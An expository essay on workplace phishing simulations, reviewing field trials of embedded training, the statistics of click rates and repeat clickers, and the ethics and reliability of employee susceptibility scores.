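# Defending People Against Personalized Persuasion, and the Ethics of Scoring Employees for Susceptibility

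## Phishing simulations, susceptibility scores and personalized persuasion

Phishing means sending messages that pose as legitimate to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password or send money. Spear phishing is phishing in which the attacker uses information about one recipient to tailor the message to that person. Email filters stop many phishing messages but not all of them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the largest source of breaches, at 16%.

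Many employers therefore test their staff with phishing simulations, which are harmless fake phishing emails sent either to see who clicks or to teach those who do. Over months, the results form a record on each person. Some employers turn that record into a susceptibility score, a number or label meant to express how likely the person is to fall for such messages. Vendors often sell it as part of a "human risk" score. A single number doesn't show that a person's susceptibility depends on the kind of message. Someone who would never open a fake parcel notice may click at once on an email about vacation days.

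Scoring employees for susceptibility is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. A persuader could use the same data. Personalized persuasion is influence adapted to what the persuader knows about the individual, and spear phishing is its criminal form. Much of it is harmless, as when a doctor explains a treatment in terms of the patient's own worries. It becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons. An AI assistant may infer from a conversation that its user is very young or in distress. The operator, the business that deploys the assistant and writes its hidden instructions, can then have it use that inference to protect the user or to sell them something.

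Does knowing who is susceptible help protect those people, and what harm does it do them? These questions apply to anyone who has this knowledge, whether a hospital's security office or a chatbot company.

### One email, from inbox to log

A hypothetical billing clerk works at a hospital that runs a phishing simulation every month. The security office, or a vendor working for it, first picks a lure, the pretext for the email. This month it is a changed vacation policy. The office sets the hospital's email system to let the fake through, since the filter might otherwise quarantine it. The link in the clerk's copy contains a code unique to her.

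When an employee clicks a link to a vacation policy in a simulated phishing email, she learns from a web page that the email was a test and gets advice on spotting the next one. This immediate teaching is called embedded training. At UC San Diego Health, the medical center that Ho and colleagues studied, one version of the page reproduced the email the employee had just fallen for and marked its warning signs in red. Other programs add mandatory training, including the year-long program that *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes, in which a message explained the test and directed the participant to the training. A colleague who deletes the email sees none of this, because only a click opens the page.

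At UC San Diego Health, the simulation platform logged whether each employee viewed the email, whether they clicked, how many seconds they spent on the training page, and whether they pressed the button to acknowledge finishing it. The industry calls an employee who clicks in several simulations a "repeat clicker." The log may also contribute to a susceptibility score, and a high score may lead to more training, tighter limits on what the employee's account can access, or a talk with their manager.

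That last stage depends on the employer. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would have no bearing on their employment. The company that Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) similarly assured the researchers that it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. Both research teams worked with anonymized data. But a platform that shows training to the person who clicked has to identify who clicked, so policy, not technology, keeps the log out of a personnel file.

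### Clicks, passwords and breaches

"Failing" a phishing test can mean different things. An employee may open the email, click the link, type a password into the linked page, or report the message to the IT department, and may do several of these in turn. None of these actions is itself a breach, in which an attacker gets into the organization's systems.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. In the study by Lain and colleagues, a company sent 117,864 simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months.

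| Share of simulated emails | *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | Lain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient opened it | 35.15% (where tracked) | not given |
| Recipient clicked (the click rate) | 12.47% | 5.67% |
| Recipient gave up a password or took a similarly dangerous step | 2.99% (where applicable) | 4.14% |
| Recipient reported it | 5.62% | about 9.4% |
| An attacker got in | not measured | not measured |

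The columns do not show whether one workforce is more careful than the other, because the lures differed and two thirds of the company's participants saw a warning above the email, which lowered the company's figures.

Each row also needs careful interpretation. An employee who did not click may have recognized the trick or may have been on leave; Ho and colleagues excluded anyone who never logged in to the email system during the study. Some employees both click and report, and the company's reporting button had a box to tick for people who had already followed the link or opened the attachment. An employee who clicks and then tells the IT department has arguably done more for her employer than one who ignored the email. At the company, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, so a click was a fairly good predictor of one. But the company neither stored the passwords people typed nor checked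 that they were real, so someone who typed nonsense out of curiosity counted the same as someone who gave away her login.

A second login check, such as a code on a phone, can stop an attacker who has stolen a password. But some attacks infect a computer as soon as the victim clicks, which is a fair reason to count every click as a failure, as Ho and colleagues do. Clicks are still only a proxy for compromise, and nearly all studies of phishing training measure clicks on simulated emails that the employer chooses. The emails at the company Lain and colleagues studied imitated broad campaigns and left out individually crafted spear phishing, so even a record of no clicks there would be little evidence of how an employee would fare against an attacker who had studied her.

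### Control groups, percentage points and false positives

The lure affects the click rate more than almost anything else. Across the ten emails that UC San Diego Health sent, the rate ranged from 1.82% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about vacation policy. Even emails on similar themes got different results. One about benefits enrollment, a topic close to vacation policy, had a click rate of 7.62%. If an employer sent the vacation email in January, trained everyone who clicked, and sent the password email in February, the click rate would fall from about 31% to about 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

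An employer can isolate the effect of training by using a control group. The employer divides staff at random, sends both groups the same emails at the same time and trains only one group. Other changes from month to month, such as an easier lure or a phishing story in the news, then affect both groups alike, so any remaining difference is due to the training. At UC San Diego Health, people in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "404" error page. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier workplace studies reported falling click rates without a true control group, which leaves open whether staff had improved or the emails had become easier to spot.

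If the click rate falls from 12% to 10%, it has fallen by 2 percentage points (the difference between the two rates), or by about 17% of the starting rate. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will naturally prefer the larger one. Percentage points are usually more useful to an employer deciding whether the training is worth the staff's time, because they give the number of clicks avoided per hundred emails. At UC San Diego Health, the average gap between trained and untrained staff was 1.7 percentage points.

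A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as vulnerable, or a message or site wrongly flagged as dangerous. Anti-phishing training can increase the second kind. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's *PhishGuru* (2009) describes a small experiment in which 14 people judged ten websites, spent 15 minutes reading standard anti-phishing material and then judged ten more. The share of phishing sites they took for real fell from 38% to 12%, but the share of real sites they took for phishing rose from 3% to 41%. A control group that spent the 15 minutes on solitaire and email showed no significant change. Counting only the phishing sites people caught would have shown the improvement but missed the rise in false positives.

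Phishing simulation logs can record clicks that employees never made. During two early months of a study at UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting let Microsoft's automatic scanner follow the links in some of the simulated emails, and the log counted these as employee clicks. The researchers removed every click that came from a Microsoft network address. An employer who skipped that step could send people to training when they hadn't clicked. Even a real click is weak evidence of a person's susceptibility. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, about 80% of those who clicked in one campaign did not click in the next.

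### Where embedded training came from

Embedded training began because people do not read security advice. In 2004 a group at Carnegie Mellon started interviewing people on the streets of Pittsburgh about phishing. *Can Phishing Be Foiled?*, the group's 2008 account in Scientific American, reports that most had never heard of it and some assumed it had "something to do with the band Phish". The researchers found that employees and customers largely ignored the warnings companies sent them, and that it was much easier to get volunteers to read an email that looked like phishing than one about security.

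Kumaraguru built a system that sent fake phishing emails and showed a short cartoon to anyone who clicked. This approach is called embedded training, a term Kumaraguru borrowed from fields such as military training, where it means teaching people during their ordinary tasks. The cartoon was meant to reach people at a "teachable moment", when they had just made the mistake and had a reason to care. The first designs worked poorly. In a pilot with ten participants, nine clicked on the first training email, and almost all of those who saw the training message were confused about why they had received it.

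The team considered showing the lesson only after people had tried to log in to the fake site, but early testers could not see what a warning about email links had to do with logging in. The team therefore showed the lesson as soon as people clicked the link. They chose this timing to teach people, not to measure risk, but it may be part of the reason so many programs now treat the click itself as the failure.

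In the laboratory experiments reported in *Protecting People from Phishing*, embedded training worked better than the usual security notices. In a 2008 field trial at Carnegie Mellon, 515 volunteers were randomly assigned to three groups, one that got no training, one that could see the cartoon once and one that could see it twice. Over 28 days, everyone received seven simulated phishing emails and three legitimate emails from the university's security office. Among people who had clicked on the first day, 54.4% of the untrained group clicked again on day 28, compared with 27.0% of the one-cartoon group and 32.5% of the two-cartoon group. Trained volunteers were no less likely than the others to follow links in the legitimate emails, so the excess suspicion seen in the website experiment did not recur.

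This was a properly controlled trial, and the effect was large, but the participants were unusual. The university had invited 21,351 people to help protect the campus from identity theft, and about 2.4% signed up. These volunteers knew they were in a study and had some interest in the subject, whereas a hospital clerk who gets a fake email during a shift has not chosen to take part.

### Regulators and insurers

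Phishing simulations spread well beyond the places that had tested them, in part because of outside pressure. Ho and colleagues note that organizations train staff partly to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines. HHS 405(d)'s *Cybersecurity Workforce Training for Large Healthcare Organizations*, a guide from a US Department of Health and Human Services program, recommends monthly phishing campaigns and calls simulations "the most effective means" of teaching staff to detect an attack, but it cites no study for this. It also advises organizations to identify employees who "open the email or click", which groups people who only read a message with people who acted on it.

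As claims from cyberattacks rose, insurers began to require specific security measures before offering cover, according to Marsh's *Cyber resilience twelve key controls to strengthen your security*, a guide from a large insurance broker. ACCA's *Cybersecurity best practice*, an accountancy body's advice to professional firms, lists regular phishing simulations among the measures insurers expect. The insurer Beazley (2023) asks applicants how often they conduct interactive phishing training. Insurers can follow up with interviews or audits, but these are expensive, and Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, write that many insurers rely mainly on the application form.

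At least one insurer has gone further and asked about results. AIG Australia's *Supplemental Questionnaire* (2021) let applicants tick a box if fewer than 15% of employees had fallen for their last simulation. Of the ten emails at UC San Diego Health, seven had failure rates below that threshold and three were well above it, although the workforce was the same throughout. An employer can therefore meet the threshold by training its staff or by choosing an easier email.

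## The UC San Diego Health trial: does training reduce clicking?

In 2023 UC San Diego Health turned its routine phishing simulations into a randomized experiment on 19,789 employees, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff. Ho and colleagues found that trained employees clicked only slightly less often than untrained ones.

### Five groups and ten emails

The medical center randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 people and kept everyone in the same group throughout. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In each of the other four, a click led to a different kind of lesson. Two of the lessons were static web pages of advice, and two were interactive exercises in which the employee answered questions about a phishing email. One lesson of each type used a stock example from Proofpoint, which supplied the platform, and the other used the email the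 employee had just clicked on.

Between January and October, the medical center ran eight simulations using ten different emails. It split each group into four subgroups that received the emails in different orders. Every email went to both trained and untrained people.

The groups were large enough to reveal a substantial effect. Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,693 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, and each group had at least 1,000 more people than that.

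### A gap of 1.7 points

The table gives the click rate for each email, first among untrained staff and then across the four trained groups.

| Email about | Untrained group | Trained groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52% to 2.41% |
| Login account | 3.44% | 0.97% to 1.27% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.02% | 6.67% to 7.01% |
| Shared document | 9.56% | 6.38% to 7.45% |
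| OneDrive medical document | 9.89% | 8.54% to 9.37% |
| DocuSign request | 11.06% | 9.75% to 10.20% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25% to 9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37% to 20.07% |
| Dress code | 29.96% | 26.88% to 27.41% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85% to 31.99% |

The largest gap between the untrained group and any trained group on the same email was 4 points, for the traffic ticket. Within each group, click rates varied by about 30 points across emails. One trained group clicked more often than the untrained group on the vacation email, and three did on the Outlook email. No kind of lesson had the lowest click rate on every email.

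The average gap over the ten emails was 1.7 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month, the order of the emails and each person's number of previous clicks. The odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ho and colleagues write that a trained employee was "9.5% less likely" to fail, but this is strictly true only of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of untrained employees click on an email, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.905 gives 0.226, which corresponds to a click rate of about 18.5%. The odds have fallen by 9.5%, but the click rate has fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or less than 8% of its starting value.

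### The annual course

Every employee also had to take a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes, made by the training vendor KnowBe4, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues compared employees by how recently they had finished the course. Earlier studies had found that scores on security quizzes rise after a course and fall back within about five months. If the course's effect on clicking faded in the same way, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who had taken it months before.

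Employees who had taken the course more recently did not click less. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds ratio for clicking was 0.998, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). A ratio below 1 means that people clicked slightly less as time passed, the opposite of what we would expect if the course helped and its effect then faded. Employees who were overdue because they had last taken the course more than a year before did about as well as those who had finished it within the past month.

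This comparison would not detect a permanent benefit, because everyone would have it. But if the benefit were permanent, there would be little reason to repeat the course every year.

### Lessons that lasted zero seconds

In a typical simulation, only about 10% of the staff clicked, so at least 90% got no lesson. Over the eight months, though, more than half of all employees clicked at least once.

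Most employees who did reach a lesson left almost at once. The trained groups opened lessons 15,332 times. The platform recorded zero seconds on the page in 37% to 51% of these sessions, depending on the kind of lesson, though some of the zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timing script. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and over three quarters within a minute. In 24% of sessions, employees pressed the button to confirm that they had finished.

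Ho and colleagues think the reason is probably that employees treat security as secondary to whatever they opened their email to do. This would also help explain why training had looked so much better in the laboratory, where volunteers had set time aside for it and sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. Boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to be the reason, since people finished 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones.

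### Employees who finished the interactive lesson

The results for interactive training look more promising. Employees who had finished at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than employees who received interactive lessons but never finished one. Finishing a static lesson made no significant difference, but each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

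The medical center assigned the lessons at random but let employees decide whether to finish them, so the results don't establish that employers should switch to interactive lessons and make everyone finish them. Someone who answers every question about phishing in the middle of a shift may be a more careful person who would have clicked less anyway. The static result has a similar problem in the opposite direction, because only people who keep clicking get the chance to finish several lessons.

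Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness explained the whole result, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because scrolling to a button takes much less patience than working through a quiz, so the two groups may not have been equally careful.

The random assignment does allow a fair comparison of whole groups, including the employees who didn't finish their lessons. Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was 13.8% in the untrained group and between 11.9% and 12.2% in all four trained groups, so the interactive lessons had no clear advantage over the other training. But employees finished only about a fifth of interactive lessons, and a real benefit to so few people would barely change a group's average. To find out whether finishing the lessons helps, an employer would have to choose people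 at random and require them to finish.

### A company where trained staff did worse

In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, half of the 14,733 participants saw a training page after they typed in a password or took another dangerous action. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half clicked 3,087 times. The halves were about equal in size, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

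The finding that training made people worse was unexpected, and the explanation is uncertain. Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants after the experiment and got 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack, but with so few answers this is only a plausible guess. The company had also run the same kind of program before the experiment, so some of the "untrained" half had probably seen training pages in earlier years.

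At the company, trained staff clicked on about one more email in a hundred than untrained staff, and at UC San Diego Health they clicked on about two fewer. Both differences are small. An older randomized trial by Caputo and colleagues (2014), which Ho and colleagues also discuss, found no significant difference after three rounds of simulations. None of the three results comes near the effect in the 2008 Carnegie Mellon trial, where one cartoon halved the rate at which volunteers clicked again four weeks later.

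### Lessons or reminders?

At UC San Diego Health, trained employees who clicked got both a lesson and the news that they had just failed a test, while the control group got neither. We can't tell from the trial which of these produced the 1.7-point difference. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the two at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. Over six weeks in 2021, the company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 of its staff. Some saw a training page as soon as they submitted a password. Others saw no page, but the next morning they got an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A control group received neither the page nor the email.

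The researchers then looked only at people who had failed at least once. Among them, 7.9% of the control group gave up a password on all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who got the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. The two treatments did not differ significantly on this measure, but the warning did better on clicks. Of the warned employees, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who got the training page. These groups are small, and the 7.9% represents ten people and the 0.7% represents one.

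If an email that teaches nothing works as well as a lesson, the lesson's content probably has little effect. Interviews with 25 of the employees support this. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they had not read it, usually because they had no time or had understood at a glance that they had failed a test. The few who did read it felt they already knew the rules, but they had fallen for every email. The interviewees valued the periodic reminder. But the warning email was more than a reminder, since it contained a threat and went to the manager, and no group in the experiment got only a reminder.

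A reminder effect would also help explain why the studies' results differ. The Swiss emails arrived about two weeks apart, while those at UC San Diego Health came monthly and those in the 15-month study came even less often. In the latter two, alertness may have worn off before the next test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a controlled test by Jensen and colleagues (2017) whose result fits this explanation. University staff and students got either rules for spotting phishing or "mindfulness" training, which teaches people to pause and think about what they are being asked to do. Ten days later, when a simulated email asked for their university passwords, the mindfulness group did better than both the rules group and an untrained group. It is unknown whether the habit of pausing would last for months.

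### A test of training given in advance

All the workplace trials described so far taught people after they made a mistake. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied mandatory training given beforehand. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched video lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practiced on sample emails, and a control group of 462 got no training until after the study. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% for the lecture group, 10.4% for the group that also practiced, and 9.8% for the control group. The differences were not statistically significant.

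Three members of the firm's security staff had rated the emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It rates an email as harder to detect if it has few visible errors and fits the recipient's ordinary work well. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. As at UC San Diego Health, the email affected the click rate much more than the training did.

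The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. The control group had only 462 people, so the margin of error around its 9.8% click rate is nearly 3 points either way. The study could therefore have missed a benefit of 1.7 points, the size that Ho and colleagues found. Its results do make a large average benefit unlikely.

Training may also have helped with the hard emails. In the statistical model, the relative benefit there was more than 9 points, while trained staff seemed to do slightly worse on the easy emails. Rozema and Davis treat this interaction as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But only about 170 untrained people can have received a hard email, so the result needs to be tested with a larger control group before anyone relies on it. The firm kept the group small because it had to train most of its staff to comply with regulations,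 which made it harder to find out whether training works.

### Before-and-after figures

The best recent results for training come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. Employees clicked, opened an attachment or gave up information in response to 8.5% of simulated phishing emails in January, before the training began, and an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work. At UC San Diego Health, people could close the training page, so the weak results there do not refute a program like this one.

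But the holding company trained everybody. It sorted employees into 30 random groups only to keep colleagues from warning one another about the tests. Without an untrained group, we can't know how the 8.5% figure would have changed without training. The 31 email templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, so the mix used in a given month could change the overall rate considerably. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when much of the staff was on vacation.

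The study also reports that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, and attributes this to the immediate feedback. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, and half of the participants got no training. The comparison is rough, because the emails differed and many of that company's emails carried warnings. Still, it shows that a figure of 70% is not evidence for training until someone has measured the same figure among untrained people.

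The study also found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the emails. Experience with the program may have protected longer-serving staff, or newcomers may not yet know what a normal email from their new employer looks like.

Vendors' figures have the same weakness. The holding company's results approached an "industry average" of 4.1%. That figure is for organizations with continuing training programs and comes from KnowBe4, which sells such programs. At UC San Diego Health, the untrained group's failure rate was below 4.1% on two of the ten emails.

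A before-and-after comparison can show an employer that staff now click less on the emails it sends. If the emails were equally hard throughout and the click rate did not change, that would be a fair sign that the program was failing. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training, although statistical adjustment helps somewhat. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Siadati and colleagues (2017) of 19,000 employees at another enterprise. It had no randomized control group but used a regression model to adjust for differences between emails, and it concluded that training helped. Randomization is better and need not be expensive. The holding company could have randomly chosen ten of its subsidiaries to start training six months after the others.

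### Reporting as a separate benefit

Click rates measure how often individuals fall for an attack. An organization can also benefit when someone reports one, because an early report lets the IT department delete the same message from everyone else's inbox. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting because employees at UC San Diego Health could report messages in several ways.

Lain and colleagues studied reporting in their 15-month study, and the results were much more encouraging than those on training. Around 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout. About 68% of their reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. An automatic system sorted the reports, so the IT staff had to judge only about one and a half emails a day. In the last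 five months, employees reported real phishing emails from 252 large campaigns, which comprised 28,830 messages. Lain and colleagues estimate that the reports would have exposed these campaigns soon after they began.

*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) is a NIST and Walmart study in which more than 50,000 Walmart employees received simulated phishing emails. Employees reported 16.81% of the emails and clicked on 7.22%. The study tested whether particular clues in an email help people detect it, not whether training does, so it isn't evidence that any training program works. It does show that reports can outnumber clicks by more than two to one in a very large workforce.

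For the organization, whether someone reports an email before anyone clicks matters as much as the totals. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 emails, and the report came first for 9 of them, typically by about half an hour. That is enough time for an automatic system to remove the message, but perhaps not for a person who has to read the report first.

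Whether training increases reporting is much less clear. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% in an early analysis of about 4,000 employees. In their full sample of 12,511, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any training, and the difference was no longer significant. The Swiss company offered some employees a box of chocolates for correct reports, but they reported no more than the others. In the 15-month study, telling people that they had caught a malicious email seemed to encourage them, but the comparison was not fully random because only people who had already made a correct report could get the praise.

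Employees also report harmless emails, which creates extra work. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) covers 50,000 emails reported by employees of a bank with a staff of about 60,000. Of these, 26.1% were malicious and 34.8% were harmless. After a large wave of phishing simulations in November 2022, reports of harmless emails seemed to rise while reports of malicious ones did not, which suggests that the simulations made people warier without making them more accurate. One spike in reports in December came from a genuine message that gave employees 60 minutes to change an expired password. Because the bank's system moved every reported email to the trash, anyone who reported a real request had to retrieve it. A bank may accept false alarms in exchange for early warning, but it should count them as well as the malicious emails that employees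 report.

### From clicks to breaches

None of these experiments measured whether training prevented a real break-in. The 252 campaigns that employees reported to the company are attacks that arrived, whether or not they succeeded. Serious breaches are too rare at any one employer for a trial to detect a difference, so the evidence has to come from comparing many organizations. Ho and colleagues cite one such study, by Kweon and colleagues (2021), which found that among 7,089 organizations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. This is the outcome that matters, but the finding is a correlation, and organizations that invest in training probably also invest in better filters and more security staff.

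In the UC San Diego Health trial, the average click rate was 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it. If real attacks had the same click rates and each recipient decided independently, training would lower the chance that at least one of five targeted employees clicks from about 52% to 47%. With a hundred targets, at least one click would be almost certain either way.

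## Seventeen campaigns at one university: do past clicks show who is susceptible?

Ordinary training lowers the average click rate so little that an employer may prefer to concentrate on the employees who need help most, and it will probably use its log of past clicks to find them. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined such a log from a university that sent its 19,341 employees about ten emails each over 17 campaigns. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so there is no untrained group for judging whether training works, but the data can be used to measure how well one click predicts the next.

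### Flagging everyone who clicked

Employees who clicked on one email were about twice as likely to click on the next one they received as those who did not (20.04% versus 9.25%).

Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff flags everyone who clicks on one email. It would flag 125 people at the university's overall click rate of 12.47%. On the next email, 25 of the flagged people and 81 of the other 875 click. If the employer takes a flag to mean "will click next time", four out of five flags are false positives. About three quarters of the clicks on the second email (81 of 106) come from people it did not flag.

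Employees report emails much more consistently than they click on them, so the log predicts reporting better than clicking. Of the employees who reported one email, 42.63% also reported the next, compared with 4.11% of those who did not. At these rates, the 5.62% of staff who report a given email will supply about 38% of the reports of the next one.

### Why clickers click again

If clickers were exactly like everyone else, about 9 in 100 would still click on the next email. There are two possible explanations for the other 11 who clicked.

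One explanation is that the click changes what the employee does later, which statisticians call state dependence. She may learn from the training page and become more careful, or she may conclude that clicking is harmless because it only opened a friendly web page. The other explanation is that employees differ in stable ways and the click changed nothing. She would then have clicked twice because she was more likely than her colleagues to click all along. She may know little about computers, or her job may require her to open messages from strangers all day.

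An employer's best response depends on which explanation is right. If one click makes an employee more likely to click again, preventing it also prevents some later clicks, and a better training page might keep one click from leading to others. If the differences between employees are stable, better filters or a change in how work requests reach the employee would probably help more.

Comparing each employee only with her own record, the obvious way to separate the two, can make random clicking look like learning. When Hydari and colleagues tried it, a click seemed to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points, a result they reject as a statistical artifact. An employee might click on two emails out of ten, purely at random. After a click, only one of the other nine emails can be a click, so her chance of clicking on the next email is 11%. After an email she ignored,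 two of the other nine are clicks, so the chance is 22%. She seems to learn from her clicks although nothing about her has changed, and an employer who ran this analysis would mistake the pattern for evidence that its training was working very well.

The researchers therefore used two corrections. The first adjusts for each employee's history, since her earlier clicks and reports affect both whether she clicks now and whether she clicks next time. They estimated her chance of clicking on each email twice, first from her job and the email alone and then with her history added, and weighted her result by the first estimate divided by the second. If a record of clicking raises her chance from 12% to 24%, her click counts half, while a click by someone with a clean record counts for more. The full weight multiplies these ratios over all her emails so far, with extreme values capped. After this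 weighting, clickers and non-clickers have similar histories, so comparing them is fairer.

The second correction accounts for stable differences between employees. Nobody can observe an employee's underlying tendency to click, so the researchers used indirect evidence of it, including her department, her job status, and whether she clicked on the first email she received, before any of the study's training pages could have affected her. If two employees match on all of these and only one has just clicked, a difference in what they do next is more likely to come from the click itself.

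Without either correction, clicking on one email is associated with an 11.6-percentage-point higher chance of clicking on the next. With both, the difference is 7.1 points. Hydari and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the traces capture people's tendencies imperfectly and the model counts whatever they miss as an effect of the earlier click. Their lower bound is 1.4 points, from a model that allows for an unmeasured tendency in each employee but cannot use the history weights.

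According to the abstract, most repeat clicking "reflects who employees are", and the paper's estimate of the share due to stable differences is roughly 85–90%. That estimate depends on using the lower bound for the effect of a click. If the true effect is 7.1 points, everything else accounts for only about 39% of the 11.6-point gap. A click could therefore account for between an eighth and three fifths of the gap, which is too wide a range to establish whether stable differences explain most repeat clicking.

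A supplementary analysis gives some support to the idea that some people are consistently more susceptible than others. If clicking changed people's behavior only temporarily, the effect should fade over time. Clickers' estimated odds of clicking again were about 2.7 times other people's odds of clicking after one month, and still about 2.3 times after six. But the same pattern would appear if clicking created a permanent bad habit, so this evidence is only suggestive.

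Stable susceptibility may also come from the job rather than the person. Wright and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Hydari and colleagues, studied 133 employees in a university's finance division and found that people in workgroups under more time pressure were more susceptible. If a billing clerk clicks because she has to open forty invoices before lunch, her replacement may well click as often.

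### Similar lures

A click on one email predicts a click on another much better when the two emails are similar. The researchers coded every email for five persuasion cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and the appearance of coming from inside the university. They measured similarity as the number of cues two emails share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a notice about a waiting fax used authority, urgency and curiosity. The next email, about a meeting message, used the same three cues and also appeared to come from inside the university, so the similarity was 3/4.

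A click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by 4.1 points when the two had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical. These estimates come from the same model as the 7.1-point upper bound, so both may be too high, but the difference between them is large.

Hydari and colleagues infer that susceptibility is a set of separate weaknesses rather than a single trait. They suggest that familiar cues trigger the same quick judgment that led to the earlier click. A simpler possibility is that employees already differ in which kinds of email fool them. The study's correction doesn't account for this, because it gives each employee one overall tendency to click, not one for each kind of email. Someone who often shops online, for example, may fall for every fake order confirmation without any click having changed her.

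On either account, a score that adds up clicks on different lures hides what the employer would most want to know. The score also depends on which emails the employer sends. An employer that keeps sending the same sort of email will find more repeat clickers than one that varies them, and the university's first two campaigns both used a fake order confirmation.

The difficulty of the emails matters too. At UC San Diego Health, only about a quarter of the staff received the dress code email, and 27.65% of those recipients clicked on it. A simple count of clicks would make the recipients look more susceptible than colleagues who never got it, so a fair score would at least have to adjust for difficulty.

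### The design of the training page

The page that opened after a click varied between campaigns, and some designs were associated with much less repeat clicking. When the page had none of the features the researchers coded, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 6.2 percentage points. The rise was 1.3 points when the page used emotional warnings or simple rules of thumb, and 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it also told people how to report suspicious emails. Pages that reproduced the email with its warning signs marked were followed by slightly more repeat clicking than pages that did not.

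These results justify an experiment, but not a redesign of every training page. The university did not assign the pages at random. The instructions on reporting first appeared in June 2018 and the emotional warnings in November 2018, so anything else that changed at the university around then could explain the results. The emotional warnings also appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who clicked on such emails were less likely to click again anyway. UC San Diego Health did randomly assign pages that marked up the email, and the employees who got them clicked about as often as those who got generic pages.

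Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were more likely to click again than those who left within ten, with rises of 8.0 and 6.9 points respectively. Hydari and colleagues think that a harmless, friendly page may embolden people. Another possible explanation is that people who read whatever opens on their screen are more inclined to open things, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

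### How many repeat clickers would chance produce?

Several clicks should be better evidence of susceptibility than one, but if enough people take enough tests, some will click repeatedly by chance. Ho and colleagues report how many employees at UC San Diego Health clicked once, twice or more over eight monthly simulations. The comparison with chance below is not in their paper, but readers can calculate it from their figures.

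The average click rate over all the emails was 12.7%. If every employee had a 12.7% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, and the clicks were independent, the probability of exactly *k* clicks would be C(8, *k*) × 0.127^*k* × 0.873^(8−*k*), where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* emails out of eight. The third column of the table uses the actual click rates of the eight most widely sent emails, instead of assuming the same rate for every email.

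| Employees who clicked at least | Chance alone, equal emails | Chance alone, actual click rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 66% | 66% | 56% |
| twice | 27% | 25% | 25.9% |
| three times | 7% | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| four times | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

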